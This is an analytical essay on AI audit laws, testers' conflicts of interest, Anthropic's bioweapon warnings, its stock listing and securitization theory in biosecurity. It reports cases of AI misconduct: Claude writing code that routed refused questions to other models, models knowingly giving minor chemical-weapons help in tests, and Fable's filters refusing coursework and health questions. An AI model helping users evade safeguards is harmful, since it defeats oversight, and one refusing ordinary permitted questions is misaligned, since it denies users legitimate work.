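### Laws that create customers

Auditors will get work from an Illinois law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10^26 operations. From January 1, 2028, each of these developers must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Neither California nor New York requires this. New York's legislature passed a similar duty in the RAISE Act, but negotiators removed it after months of heavy influence from industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human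 Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The centre also says that the technology lobby fought the Illinois bill, but that Anthropic and OpenAI, which will both have to pay for audits, did not join in.

Illinois auditors will mostly do what Hendrycks described. They must report whether a developer complied with the law's safety framework requirements (DLA Piper, 2026). The framework must cover catastrophic risks, including help with weapons that cause mass casualties. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer ran the biological tests it had promised without judging whether those tests were adequate.

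Much of the new money may go to accountants and large consultancies, with less for virologists. But auditors must also have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, which should help specialist firms and large firms that have bought them, as Deloitte did. The market will be small at first. If eight developers qualified and each paid $2 million a year (both figures are hypothetical), the audits would bring in $16 million annually. That would be negligible for a global consultancy, but a share of it could double a small testing group's income.

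California has done more to organise those who sell AI assessments. CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026. SB 813 sets up a system to recognise independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls its framework voluntary. The California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of SB 813, lists an organisation called Fathom as the bill's source.

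A voluntary scheme does not guarantee assessors any customers. It could still become valuable if insurers, large buyers or courts started to treat a state-recognised assessment as proof that a company took care. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) says AB 1405 would set minimum standards for AI audits under any state law, so the register could matter more if California later made audits compulsory.

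### Which way the money pulls

All testers benefit when a law makes testing compulsory, but a tester that upsets a client bears the loss alone. Suppose ten testers would equally share a new market worth $20 million a year, and one of them could raise the chance of the law passing by one percentage point with an alarming speech. The speech would be worth about $20,000 a year to that tester, or 1% of its $2 million share. Now suppose a harsh report on a client's model has a 20% chance of losing the tester a $500,000 contract. The expected loss is $100,000, so the tester gains more by being lenient than by raising alarm. The speech would have to raise the law's chances by five points to be worth as much. Few testers have that much influence, although a biologist who presents test tubes at the White House might.

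The same tester could tell senators that AI in general is becoming dangerous while telling each client that the client's model is safe enough to release. Critics who look only for exaggeration in public testimony would miss the leniency in private reports.

Testers' incentives also depend on what their clients want. Anthropic was preparing to warn the Senate in 2023, so a worrying result may have been useful to it, and Gryphon had little commercial reason to play the danger down. A developer hiring an auditor in 2028 will usually want a report that finds little danger. Once a law requires testing, testers no longer need to persuade anyone that it is necessary and must instead compete for developers' business. They are therefore probably most likely to exaggerate the danger before a mandate and to understate it afterward.

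Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the banks' own mortgage investments and could switch to a competitor. The agencies gave high ratings to many investments that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark point out that the agencies were shielded from liability for their mistakes and had no formal government oversight. They treat this failure and the weak government supervision of Boeing before two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed as warnings for their own proposal.

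Bad biological testing would be harder to expose than bad credit ratings. Investors found out within a few years that many ratings were wrong. Biological attacks are so rare that a lenient tester might never face a disaster that proved it wrong, and an alarmist could always say that the attack had not happened yet.

### What would reduce the conflict

The easiest remedy is disclosure. Testers could publish who pays them and how much of their income comes from each developer, and witnesses could declare any shares they own before they testify. This would have answered much of the complaint about Hendrycks. Disclosure helps less with test results, because a reader who learns that a tester gets half its income from Anthropic still doesn't know how much to adjust its findings. Illinois requires developers to publish a summary of each audit, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency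 and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but a summary can leave out the most useful criticism.

Illinois also bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. Like the divestment at Gray Swan, this rule addresses shareholdings. It does little about fees, since the developer still hires the auditor and can hire a different one next year. A company that only tests models would still depend on testing for its income after any divestment.

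Pooled funding would make a tester's next fee depend less on what it reports. Every large developer would pay into a fund, perhaps in proportion to its revenue, and an independent board would pay the testers. No single company could punish a harsh report by withdrawing its money, though all of them might still press the board to keep testing cheap and easy. Governments could fund the work instead, as Britain's did with Gray Swan's contract. But a government tester also has a budget to defend, and ministers who want AI investment may not welcome bad news. Boeing's case shows the harm that can follow when legislators underfund an inspector.

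A regulator could go further and assign the testers itself. The developer would still pay, but it could not choose a lenient tester, and testers would have to satisfy the regulator to get more work. Hadfield and Clark prefer to let developers choose, because they think competition will produce better and cheaper methods of testing. They rely on the government to catch testers that cut corners. That could work for self-driving cars, since officials can count crashes. The proposal is weakest for bioweapons, the example Hadfield and Clark use to illustrate it, because there are almost no incidents to count and the experts who grant licences would have to judge the quality of the testing directly. Hadfield and Clark also concede that competition may fail where only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI.

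Assigning testers to models would be more reliable if the regulator sometimes gave the same model to two testers without telling either what the other had found. A tester that regularly reported more or less danger than its peers would have to explain why. Finding enough qualified people is difficult. Hadfield and Clark note that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI. Such backgrounds are hard to avoid in a new field, but the regulator could at least keep testers from evaluating their recent employers' models.

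## Do warnings about bioweapons help an AI company sell?

Some critics think an AI company profits from saying that its own model is dangerous, even though a testing firm that reports the same thing may lose the company as a client. A model that could coach someone through making a biological weapon would have to know a lot of biology and reason well for months, and a drug company would pay for a model like that. A bank might conclude that a model capable of something so difficult could also handle its paperwork. The AI company doesn't have to advertise these abilities, because customers, investors and journalists infer them from the warning.

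Critics who make this charge seldom separate its claim about effects from its claim about intentions. Warnings may bring in business even if the people who give them never think about sales. A marketing department might also play up the danger to increase sales and find that it puts customers off.

### Does danger sell?

Research on other products gives the idea some support. In *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit* (1996), the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack found that warning labels made students more interested in watching violent films. *Positive Effects of Negative Publicity* (2010), by Jonah Berger, Alan Sorensen and Scott Rasmussen, found that a bad review in the New York Times raised sales of books by little-known authors by 45%, apparently because readers learned from it that the books existed. For established authors, a bad review cut sales by 15%.

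Anthropic was already famous by 2026, so on that evidence bad publicity should have hurt it. But a bad review implies that a book is poor, whereas a bioweapon warning implies that a model is alarmingly good at science. The students Bushman and Stack studied were in a position closer to that of AI buyers, though choosing a film is a small decision, and a company can try a model before it signs a contract. A more relevant experiment would be to show purchasing managers the same description of a model, with or without a paragraph on biological weapons, and ask how much they would pay.

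In *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, used the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its technology and turns them into warnings. He criticized academics and journalists more than companies. A biosecurity researcher who repeats a developer's claims about its own model may unintentionally be giving that model free advertising.

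Anthropic can also advertise its models' skill in biology without warning about bioweapons. In *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), the company reported that Claude designed proteins that attached to 14 of 15 chosen targets. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs worked, compared with 10–15% in a typical project. A drug company would learn far more from these figures than from a warning about bioterrorism.

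### The stock-market listing

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It sold the shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion (The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026). They closed that day at about $97. At that price Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion "fully diluted", which includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

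Charles Wilcox, a software engineer and business adviser, attacked Anthropic the following week in a column for the conservative outlet The Blaze. Wilcox (2026) wrote that the company had not reached a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion "simply by out-innovating its rivals", but had also used "relentless, sci-fi warnings", including one about dangerous artificial organisms, to win tighter rules. His figure is about right for the fully diluted share count at the offer price, but he did not show that any investor had paid more because of a warning.

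Anthropic's founders had a financial incentive. Amodei and his six co-founders owned about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). If warnings raised the share price by 1%, that stake would be worth about $1.5 billion more.

Investors seem to have been thinking about things other than bioweapons warnings. The Paypers reported that in early October, prospective buyers thought a valuation of up to $2 trillion was fair for Anthropic. They lowered their estimate to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances, and lowered it again after technology shares fell sharply on November 5. Seven technology companies, including Nvidia and Google, bought another $26 billion of shares privately, and they would have known how capable Claude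 was without news coverage. One research firm expected index funds, which buy shares automatically, to take up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year.

Anthropic's prospectus warned that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the means of overseeing it. The warning is poor evidence for either side, because a company selling shares has to disclose serious risks, and investors can sue over the ones it leaves out.

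### The launch and suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that restricted a wide range of biological questions. Soon afterwards Amodei published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that compared AI's strategic importance to that of nuclear weapons and asked for government power to block unsafe models. The US government then used a different power, an export-control directive, to order that access be suspended for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic took the model down for about 18 days.

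In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post on Cremieux's newsletter, an anonymous biologist argued that Anthropic was partly to blame for this. The biologist called the company's approach to biology "a confused mixture of ungrounded rhetoric, poor execution, and fear-mongering". According to the post, Fable's filters at launch blocked questions about undergraduate coursework and users' own health. The biologist feared that such filters might become compulsory for every new model, and that heavy regulation of existing biotechnology would follow.

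The post opened with an advertisement for Mechanize, a start-up that hopes to automate much of human work with AI. A company like that stands to lose from strict AI rules, but there is no sign that Mechanize influenced the argument, and anyone with access to Fable could have checked whether it refused a coursework question. The author's anonymity is a bigger problem, because readers cannot tell what the author stood to gain.

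The biologist's best argument was that progress in biology depends on slow experiments with living things, which reasoning cannot replace. If so, a capable chatbot would speed up a weapons project less than Anthropic fears. Yet the biologist also warned that regulation could hold back models that might greatly speed up the search for new treatments. Slow experiments should limit both kinds of work, unless something makes weapons harder to develop than medicines.

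If Anthropic meant its warnings as advertising, they were expensive, because it lost its best model for 18 days. Simon Wain-Hobson, a retired virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, cited figures showing that Anthropic's revenue rose 45% to $16.8 billion in the three months to the end of September (Wain-Hobson). If that rise was over the previous quarter, the company took in about $127 million a day in the spring. Losing even a tenth of that for 18 days would have cost about $230 million. The later growth suggests that the suspension did little lasting damage.

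But harm to a company is evidence of its sincerity only if the company expected that harm, and Anthropic may not have expected the government to go so far. The biologist also linked the directive mainly to Anthropic's claims about Fable's hacking ability, so the biological warnings may have contributed little to it.

The filters are better evidence, because Anthropic chose them even though they annoyed biologists, whose business it was seeking, by refusing their questions. Fortune (2026) reported that in February Anthropic had announced partnerships with two leading research organisations, the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. In the week that Fable returned, Anthropic launched a product called Claude Science and said it would develop its own drugs, according to *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026).

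A critic could reply that the drug plans give Anthropic another motive for warning about bioweapons. If the company used its best models for its own research while filters kept other laboratories from doing the same, it would gain an advantage worth more than publicity. For now this is only a suspicion, and Anthropic could largely dispel it by giving rival drug developers the same access as its own scientists.

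### The September misuse report

On September 10, 2026, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a 154-page account of how people had abused its models over the previous months. Most of it concerned hacking, fraud, surveillance and conventional weapons. One part described five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. Anthropic believed it was the first private company to publish such evidence.

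| Subject of the research | What Claude did | How the safeguards responded |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus more harmful, at a military institute | Later helped to edit write-ups of the research | Blocked the requests for help with a grant application |
| Bird flu's adaptation to mammals | Gave mostly clerical help | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Allowed it, since the research focused on weakening the virus |
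| Venom molecules, mainly for painkillers and other medicines | Helped to build a catalogue and a design tool | Largely allowed it |
| Redesigned toxins, for a national research programme | Co-wrote progress reports that kept the toxins' identities vague | Largely allowed it |

Anthropic called the users "working scientists" and did not claim to have caught any of them making a weapon. It wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm," and said the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat from Claude's help. It was worried that researchers linked to hostile states were routinely getting around its controls. In 30 days of activity associated with such states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

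Much of the press coverage was more alarming. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said that scientists had used the models "to develop biological weapons". Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* made much the same claim. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reported the company's uncertainty about intent but still described all 35 efforts as potentially concerning.

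Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before its release, also went further than Anthropic. Volz quotes him in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* as calling the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said more cautiously in the same article that nobody knew whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised".

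Anthropic's document was cautious, but the headlines about it were frightening. A skilled publicist might aim for that result, but it also tends to happen when anyone publishes something about germs and AI. Anthropic did contribute to it by titling the bird flu case "A research program engineering highly pathogenic mammal-adapted avian influenza" before explaining that the plan was in its very early phases.

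### Was it ordinary research?

Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told the journal *Science* that many, if not all, of the experiments were basic biology, according to a Greek summary, Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. He worried that companies like Anthropic could decide which research was dangerous and shut it down. Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, thought that scientists could have managed without AI in every example he had seen, but that AI put such work within reach of more people.

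Wain-Hobson, who has campaigned for years against experiments that make viruses more dangerous, took the opposite view. In *Anthropic Park*, he wrote that the only reason to do the chikungunya work today was "to threaten or do harm". He later complained that none of the experts in the *Science* article had mentioned that all five users tried to hide their identities and get around the safeguards. He thought conscientious researchers would not do this.

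The secrecy is weaker evidence than he suggests. Anthropic does not serve some countries, so a scientist in one of them has to hide their location to use Claude, even for work on a vaccine. The platform in the chikungunya case sent refused questions to a competitor's more permissive model, but the anonymous biologist who was annoyed with Fable might have welcomed such a service too. It is harder to explain why a researcher would want the identities of toxins kept vague in official progress reports. The reason could be commercial or military confidentiality, but it could also be a harmful purpose.

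Biosecurity scholars were similarly divided over what the cases meant. Gregory Koblentz of George Mason University said it was impossible to tell whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. He would want to see the researchers' publications, their institutions' affiliations and their funding, most of which Anthropic had withheld. Kevin Esvelt of MIT agreed that the cases were not evidence of an imminent attack. He was still very worried, because AI was speeding up advanced biology while trust in US health agencies was declining and the country relied on foreign suppliers for drugs and vaccines.

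Some of these experts have a stake in this debate. Virologists who study dangerous mutations would lose freedom if Anthropic's view became government policy, while opponents of that research gain a new argument. But the disagreement is mostly about intent, and Koblentz's list of missing evidence would be useful to both sides.

### Telling disclosure from promotion

The timing of the report raised suspicion. WDBO, an American radio station, pointed out that Anthropic published it two days after one of its researchers resigned with a warning about AI, and while the company was preparing to sell shares. But the report was part of a series that began in March 2025. Anthropic had also banned several of the accounts in May, so it could have described them at the June launch if it had wanted to use them to advertise Fable.

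The timing of a warning close to a commercial event is weak evidence of a sales motive if the company often has such events. Suppose Anthropic has 12 launches, funding rounds or other big commercial events a year, spaced evenly. About 92% of days would then fall within two weeks of one, and so would most warnings, even if the company chose their dates at random. Critics would have a better case if warnings became much more frequent before share sales than after them, or if Anthropic held back a finished report until a launch.

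Whether readers can check the claims is a better test, and Anthropic did less well on it. An X user quoted by The National (2026) complained that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified". Anthropic withheld the names of scientists, institutions and countries to protect people who may have done nothing wrong, which is reasonable. But in the same document it named Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, rivals it accused of copying Claude's abilities, and said how many exchanges were involved. Readers therefore got much less detail about the most frightening claims than about those involving Anthropic's competitors.

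Anthropic could let outsiders check the biological cases without publicly naming anyone. A panel that the company had not chosen, with at least one sceptic such as Andersen, could read the original conversations and publish its view of each. Anthropic could also repeat its 30-day count every quarter and publish the result even when it found nothing worrying. A company interested only in publicity would have little reason to publish such a result.

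Warning that a model knows too much biology can make it look capable, but disclosing that its safeguards failed is also a poor way to advertise it. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that two of its models had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in tests, as Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) describes. In September it admitted that the operator of the platform in the chikungunya case had regained access within days of a ban. Claude had also written much of the code that sent forbidden questions to other models.

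These admissions did support a conclusion that suited Anthropic commercially, which was that it could safely offer advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users. It already sold restricted models to vetted organisations. This commercial interest does not make the failures less real, but it is a reason to ask whether cheaper safeguards would work.

By September, Anthropic also knew that alarming the government could hurt its business, because it had lost its best model for 18 days that summer. It published the report anyway, about ten weeks before selling shares. Common Dreams reported that Representative Greg Casar promptly cited it as proof that Congress should ban dangerous uses of AI. He and Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI. Publishing despite the risk of a government reaction is some evidence of sincerity, though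 Anthropic may have judged that risk small, because a report about catching foreign users could reassure officials who had just restricted foreign access.

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that the industry's fear of AI was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives sounded calmer in public than in private. Wilcox objected that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon the next day. The firm's work helps explain why so many people heard him, but it is no reason to think he was wrong. But Coxon was talking about AI killing everyone, so his account is weaker evidence about warnings of bioweapons.

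Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, economists can test part of the charge. They could compare the share price with the wider market on days when the company publishes a biological warning and no other important news. They would need many such days, since a single rise or fall could easily be chance. If the shares usually rose, investors would seem to treat danger as a sign of power, whereas if they usually fell, the founders would usually lose money by giving a warning.

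## How do scholars explain why a technology comes to be seen as a bioweapon threat?

Long before ChatGPT, scholars were working on questions like why senators and officials believe warnings about AI and bioweapons. Those who study international security ask how a problem becomes an emergency. Sociologists of science, who watch how researchers work, examined an earlier claim that synthetic biology would soon let almost anyone make a biological weapon. Synthetic biology aims to make living things easier to engineer.

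### How a problem becomes an emergency

The United States declared a war on terrorism, though road accidents kill far more Americans. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde tried to explain why some dangers get this kind of response and others don't. They used the term "securitization" for the process by which people come to accept an issue as a grave threat that justifies exceptional measures.

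Securitization begins when someone, usually a person with authority such as a president, a general or a respected scientist, says that a threat endangers the survival of something precious, such as a country or the health of its people. An audience that matters, such as a legislature or the voters, must then accept the claim. If it does, the speaker can take measures that the audience would not normally tolerate, such as secrecy, detention or spending without the usual debate. A speaker whom the audience ignores has made only a "securitizing move".

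Buzan and his co-authors thought that calling something a security issue was an action as well as a description. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* explains that they compared it to placing a bet or naming a ship. Just as making a promise creates an obligation, getting an audience to accept that something is a threat creates permission for measures that would not otherwise be allowed.

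They also argued that a warning is more likely to succeed if the speaker has authority, if it follows the usual pattern of a looming disaster and a way out, and if its subject already has a menacing reputation, as germs do. Stritzel (2007) complained that the theory was often too vague and that parts of it were in tension. The theory is also weak on the audience. According to E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*, it assumes that listeners are receptive and simply accept or reject a claim. Senators, however, bargain, accept half of a claim and change their minds after an election.

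Members of this group, known as the Copenhagen School, distrusted the process they had described. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) reports that they worried talk of security could lead to excessive, escalating responses outside normal legal and political limits. The theory therefore appeals to people who think a danger is exaggerated. However, it explains why people accept a threat, not how serious the threat is, so it could describe the response to a real asteroid heading for Earth and to an imaginary one in exactly the same way.

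### Threats and risks

Many warnings lead to measures milder than emergency powers, so in 2016 Thomas Diez, Franziskus von Lucke and Zehra Wellmann divided securitization into two kinds. "Threatification" means presenting a danger as immediate and calling for drastic action, while "riskification" means presenting it as distant or diffuse and calling for monitoring and precaution. Corry had earlier argued, in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, that the politics of risk was not a form of securitization, because it deals with the conditions that make harm possible rather than its direct causes. Under both accounts, bombing an enemy's weapons laboratory is a response to a threat, while inspecting all of a country's own laboratories is risk management.

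Kelle and Dando (2026), in *Gain-of-function virology as dual-use research of concern*, apply the distinction to three American disputes about virus research. The first followed the anthrax letters of 2001. A committee of the US National Academies, made up mostly of life scientists, reviewed several published experiments that had alarmed the press. It took a fairly benign view of them and in 2004 recommended a review system that relied heavily on scientists governing themselves. In 2007, a new advisory board proposed that the researcher in charge of a project should be the first to judge whether others could misuse it. Kelle and Dando class this as a weak form of riskification.

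The next dispute began in the early 2010s, when two teams made a bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. The scientists voluntarily paused such work for most of 2012, and in 2014 the government stopped new funding for some of it after accidents at federal laboratories. The later rules still relied on weighing risks against benefits. In 2025, Gerald Epstein, whom Kelle and Dando cite, counted only four projects that had gone through the special reviews.

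Covid-19 changed the politics of biological research in the United States. Some senators came to believe that research in Wuhan had caused the pandemic, and a Senate hearing in June 2024 gave scientists who shared that view a chance to argue for legally binding regulation. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives an organism abilities it did not have before. He described it as a serious danger to American lives. Kelle and Dando call this change threatification. Their explanation does not depend on whether the virus came from a laboratory, which they say cannot be decided from the public information available.

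The line between riskification and threatification is not very sharp. The government stopped funding certain experiments in both 2014 and 2025, yet Kelle and Dando classify the first decision as riskification and the second as threatification, largely because of who was speaking and how urgent the danger sounded. The labels therefore describe the political mood better than the severity of a policy.

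Kelle and Dando's history also describes scientists successfully presenting their work as safe. In 1975 leading biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss genetic engineering and chose not to address its possible use in weapons. For most of the past 25 years, American life scientists used their authority to keep restrictions on their work light. In *The Ethics and Governance of Dual-Use Synthetic Biology*, Brett Edwards (2014) similarly found that scientists and industry had done much to shape the British and American governments' responses to synthetic biology. Respected people with an interest in continuing their work can persuade an audience that a technology is harmless, and scholars can study how they do so just as they study how people raise alarm about a technology.

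### Five myths about synthetic biology

The closest precedent for the argument about AI is *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014), by Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, three researchers at King's College London. Lentzos later wrote about how donors steer the field. Drawing on years of attending scientific and security meetings, the three identified five beliefs that people there treated as obvious. They called these beliefs "myths" because, in their view, the beliefs rested on misleading assumptions and speculation about the future kept turning into statements about the present. They said they did not mean that the beliefs were false or that there was no threat.

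The most important belief was that synthetic biology was "de-skilling" biology, so that terrorists could soon exploit it without much training. Jefferson and colleagues replied that professional laboratories were still struggling with every stage of the work. They cited studies of undergraduates in an annual competition to engineer living cells. Senior scientists guided the students, but the students still specialised quickly because they had no time to teach one another. One student who had hoped to try both computer modelling and laboratory work gave up the laboratory work after a few weeks.

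A related belief was that amateurs working in garages and community laboratories would provide terrorists with knowledge and tools. According to Jefferson and colleagues, trained biologists working in their spare time did most of the sophisticated work in those places. Novices had trouble with the basics. Members of a Manchester group said it had taken them weeks to learn to handle small amounts of liquid properly.

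People at the meetings also believed that cheap mail-order DNA would make it easy to create dangerous viruses. Jefferson and colleagues answered that buying genetic material is only the start of a difficult process. They relied on Kathleen Vogel's interviews with the scientists who had built a poliovirus from published information in 2002. Vogel found that their success had depended on a craft skill that the published method did not convey. Jefferson and colleagues added that the price of synthetic DNA had hardly fallen since 2008, though this argument was likely to become outdated sooner than the others.

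The fourth myth was that scientists could design radically new germs. Jefferson and colleagues pointed out that nobody had designed the result in either of the two most cited experiments. One result surprised the researchers, and the other came from chance mutations after attempts at design had failed. Soviet weapons scientists had often found that improving one property of a germ spoiled another.

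Finally, people assumed that terrorists wanted biological weapons to kill on a huge scale. Jefferson and colleagues described the three confirmed attempts to use biological agents in terrorist attacks on people as small efforts to cause panic and disruption. They also pointed out that to turn a germ into a weapon, an attacker would still have to produce, store and spread it, and that people with far more resources than a lone terrorist had failed at each of these steps.

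The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, one of the three cases, fits their argument badly. It had a well-equipped laboratory and tried repeatedly to spread anthrax around Tokyo, so it does not seem to have wanted only to cause a panic. It failed to make anyone ill because it lacked the skill. Aum is therefore good evidence that skill is a barrier but poor evidence that terrorists lack ambition. Amodei worries about groups like this, which have the motive but lack the ability.

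Most of the replies to the five myths draw on the idea of tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi summarised in 1966 as "we can know more than we can tell". The sociologist Harry Collins later divided it into three types. Weak tacit knowledge could be written down, but nobody has done so. Somatic tacit knowledge is a bodily ability that people gain by practising, such as riding a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge exists only in a group whose members know different things and have learned to work together.

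Jefferson and colleagues used these ideas both to estimate the danger and to criticise how the debate was framed. People who think of a weapon as a recipe worry about publications and ingredients, while people who think of it as the product of an experienced team ask who has the skills and where they got them. The recipe view directs attention to outsiders, although the FBI attributed the deadliest of the three attacks, the anthrax letters, to a scientist working for the army.

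### Promise and peril in the same sentence

It is easier to see why security officials would repeat the five myths than why scientists would say that their own field might help terrorists. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, traced the scientists' warnings to their promises about the field. Leading synthetic biologists said that their methods would turn biology into engineering, so that people would no longer need years of training. This promise helped to attract money and political support, but it also implied that terrorists could use the methods.

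In a 2003 report meant to win US government funding, Drew Endy, one of the founders of synthetic biology, wrote that technologies for engineering biology seemed inevitable and their distribution "uncontrollable". Six years later, two political scientists and a biologist accepted the promoters' claims about the field and described it as a "sustained, well-funded assault" on the need for tacit knowledge, and therefore on one of the main barriers to biological weapons.

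Marris and colleagues saw the argument go in a circle at a workshop they held in London in February 2014. Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a specialist in the history of weapons programmes, described the practical obstacles those programmes had faced. Synthetic biologists replied that engineering would remove many of these obstacles. When the security experts said this frightened them, some of the synthetic biologists explained that de-skilling did not mean what it seemed to mean. One compared biology to aircraft manufacture, which is highly systematic but still beyond the ordinary person.

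Marris and colleagues believed the change of meaning was unconscious rather than a lie by the scientists, and that every institution leaves out facts that get in the way of its work. They also cite an account of how Endy, around 2010, began to play down the field's novelty and risk in front of powerful people who might have worried about them. But when Marris claimed on Twitter in 2014 that no student team in the annual competition could make a virus, Endy disagreed.

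Professional interests may shape both warnings about bioweapons and scholars' explanations of those warnings. A government official quoted by Marris and colleagues joked that people in his job were "paid to be paranoid". Jefferson and colleagues admitted that researchers in their own field emphasise complexity and social factors partly "to justify the need for our expertise". Their centre was a partnership with synthetic biologists and aimed to influence how synthetic biology developed.

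Similarly, an AI company that tells investors its model will do the work of a team of scientists can't easily tell senators that the model would be useless to a weapons team. Marris and colleagues noticed that the obstacles that make weapons difficult to develop also slow down useful products. This gives outsiders a fairly simple way to check whether a company or critic is being consistent. Anyone who expects AI to transform drug discovery within a few years but to offer no help with weapons should be able to name an obstacle that affects only weapons, and anyone who predicts the reverse should be able to name one that affects only drug discovery.

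### How the story took hold

In *Framing Biosecurity* (2008), Vogel called the usual account the "biotech revolution" model, in which biotechnology spreads and gets easier every year, so the danger of attack must rise with it. She and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared this model with the history of the American, Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes. Each stage needed different experts, who had to cooperate, and moving from one stage to the next could take years even for well-funded states. They concluded that official assessments had neglected these obstacles and paid too much attention to materials and published information.

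Marris and colleagues found some evidence of that neglect when they searched the main policy reports on synthetic biology and biosecurity. None of the six most influential reports used the term "tacit knowledge". They also compared two articles by Jonathan Tucker, a well-known weapons expert. His 2006 article, which did not mention tacit knowledge, had 96 citations, while his 2011 article, which discussed it in depth, had five. The older article had more time to collect citations, but it still averaged about 12 a year, compared with fewer than two for the later one.

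Individuals spread the story from one institution to another. Tara O'Toole, the main author of two exercises that simulated smallpox attacks, became a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security. In 2011 she told the Senate that the tools for making a biological weapon were "increasingly accessible". According to Jefferson and colleagues, scenarios like hers often assumed that disease would spread much faster than it had in past natural outbreaks. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of biological weapons, complained that American officials kept citing Aum as proof that such weapons were easy to make, although the government, in classified assessments, agreed with him that the cult had failed.

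The biotech revolution model also remained in use after a forecast failed. In 2008 a US government commission predicted that terrorists would probably use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, and thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. No mass-casualty biological attack occurred. One estimate put American spending on civilian biodefence since 2001 at more than $70 billion by then, and a supporter of the model could argue that the spending deterred attackers. That is possible, but the model is hard to test if both an attack and the absence of one count as evidence for it.

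The newer field of cyberbiosecurity, which deals with cyberattacks on biological data, laboratories and medicine factories, shows how two existing threats can be combined into a new one. Fouad (2024), in *Cyberbiosecurity in the new normal*, traces the field to discussions in 2014 about how to secure the biological laboratories of the future. The Pentagon funded a project on the subject in 2017, and eight US government agencies attended a workshop that introduced the concept. Fouad found that writers in the field insist that the danger is new and distinct, rely on imagined future attacks, and concentrate on attacks that would cause physical harm. Some also use the claim of novelty to ask for funding, arguing that the greatest threat to the field is a lack of money.

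Fouad argues that such scenarios obscure more ordinary attacks, though she does not try to show that the danger is unreal. Proponents worry about open databases of genetic information, but she knew of no reported attack on them. Meanwhile, hackers had reached ancestry data on seven million customers of the testing company 23andMe. She compares the field's scenarios to early warnings of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor", which helped give militaries a large role in computer security while ordinary attacks became routine.

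### Does AI fit the pattern?

The warnings about AI and biology since 2023 closely follow the theory's first two steps. The speakers had authority, because few people knew more about the models than Amodei or more about germs than Casagrande. They said millions of lives were at stake. Amodei's Senate testimony also had the usual elements of a security warning: a danger, a deadline and a way out.

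AI companies are unusual among those who warn of threats because they are warning about their own product. Listeners can therefore ask why they don't stop making it. This weakens the companies' authority, and under the theory a speaker's authority is one of the main conditions for a warning to succeed. Sacks's accusation of fear-mongering fits this account, because an opponent who can't disprove a threat may still persuade the audience to distrust the person who warned of it.

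Biden accepted much of the warning about AI and bioweapons, Newsom accepted the concern but vetoed the bill, and Trump responded more to hacking. A theory in which a single audience accepts or rejects a warning cannot easily describe these responses, because several audiences seem to have judged this one separately, one after another.

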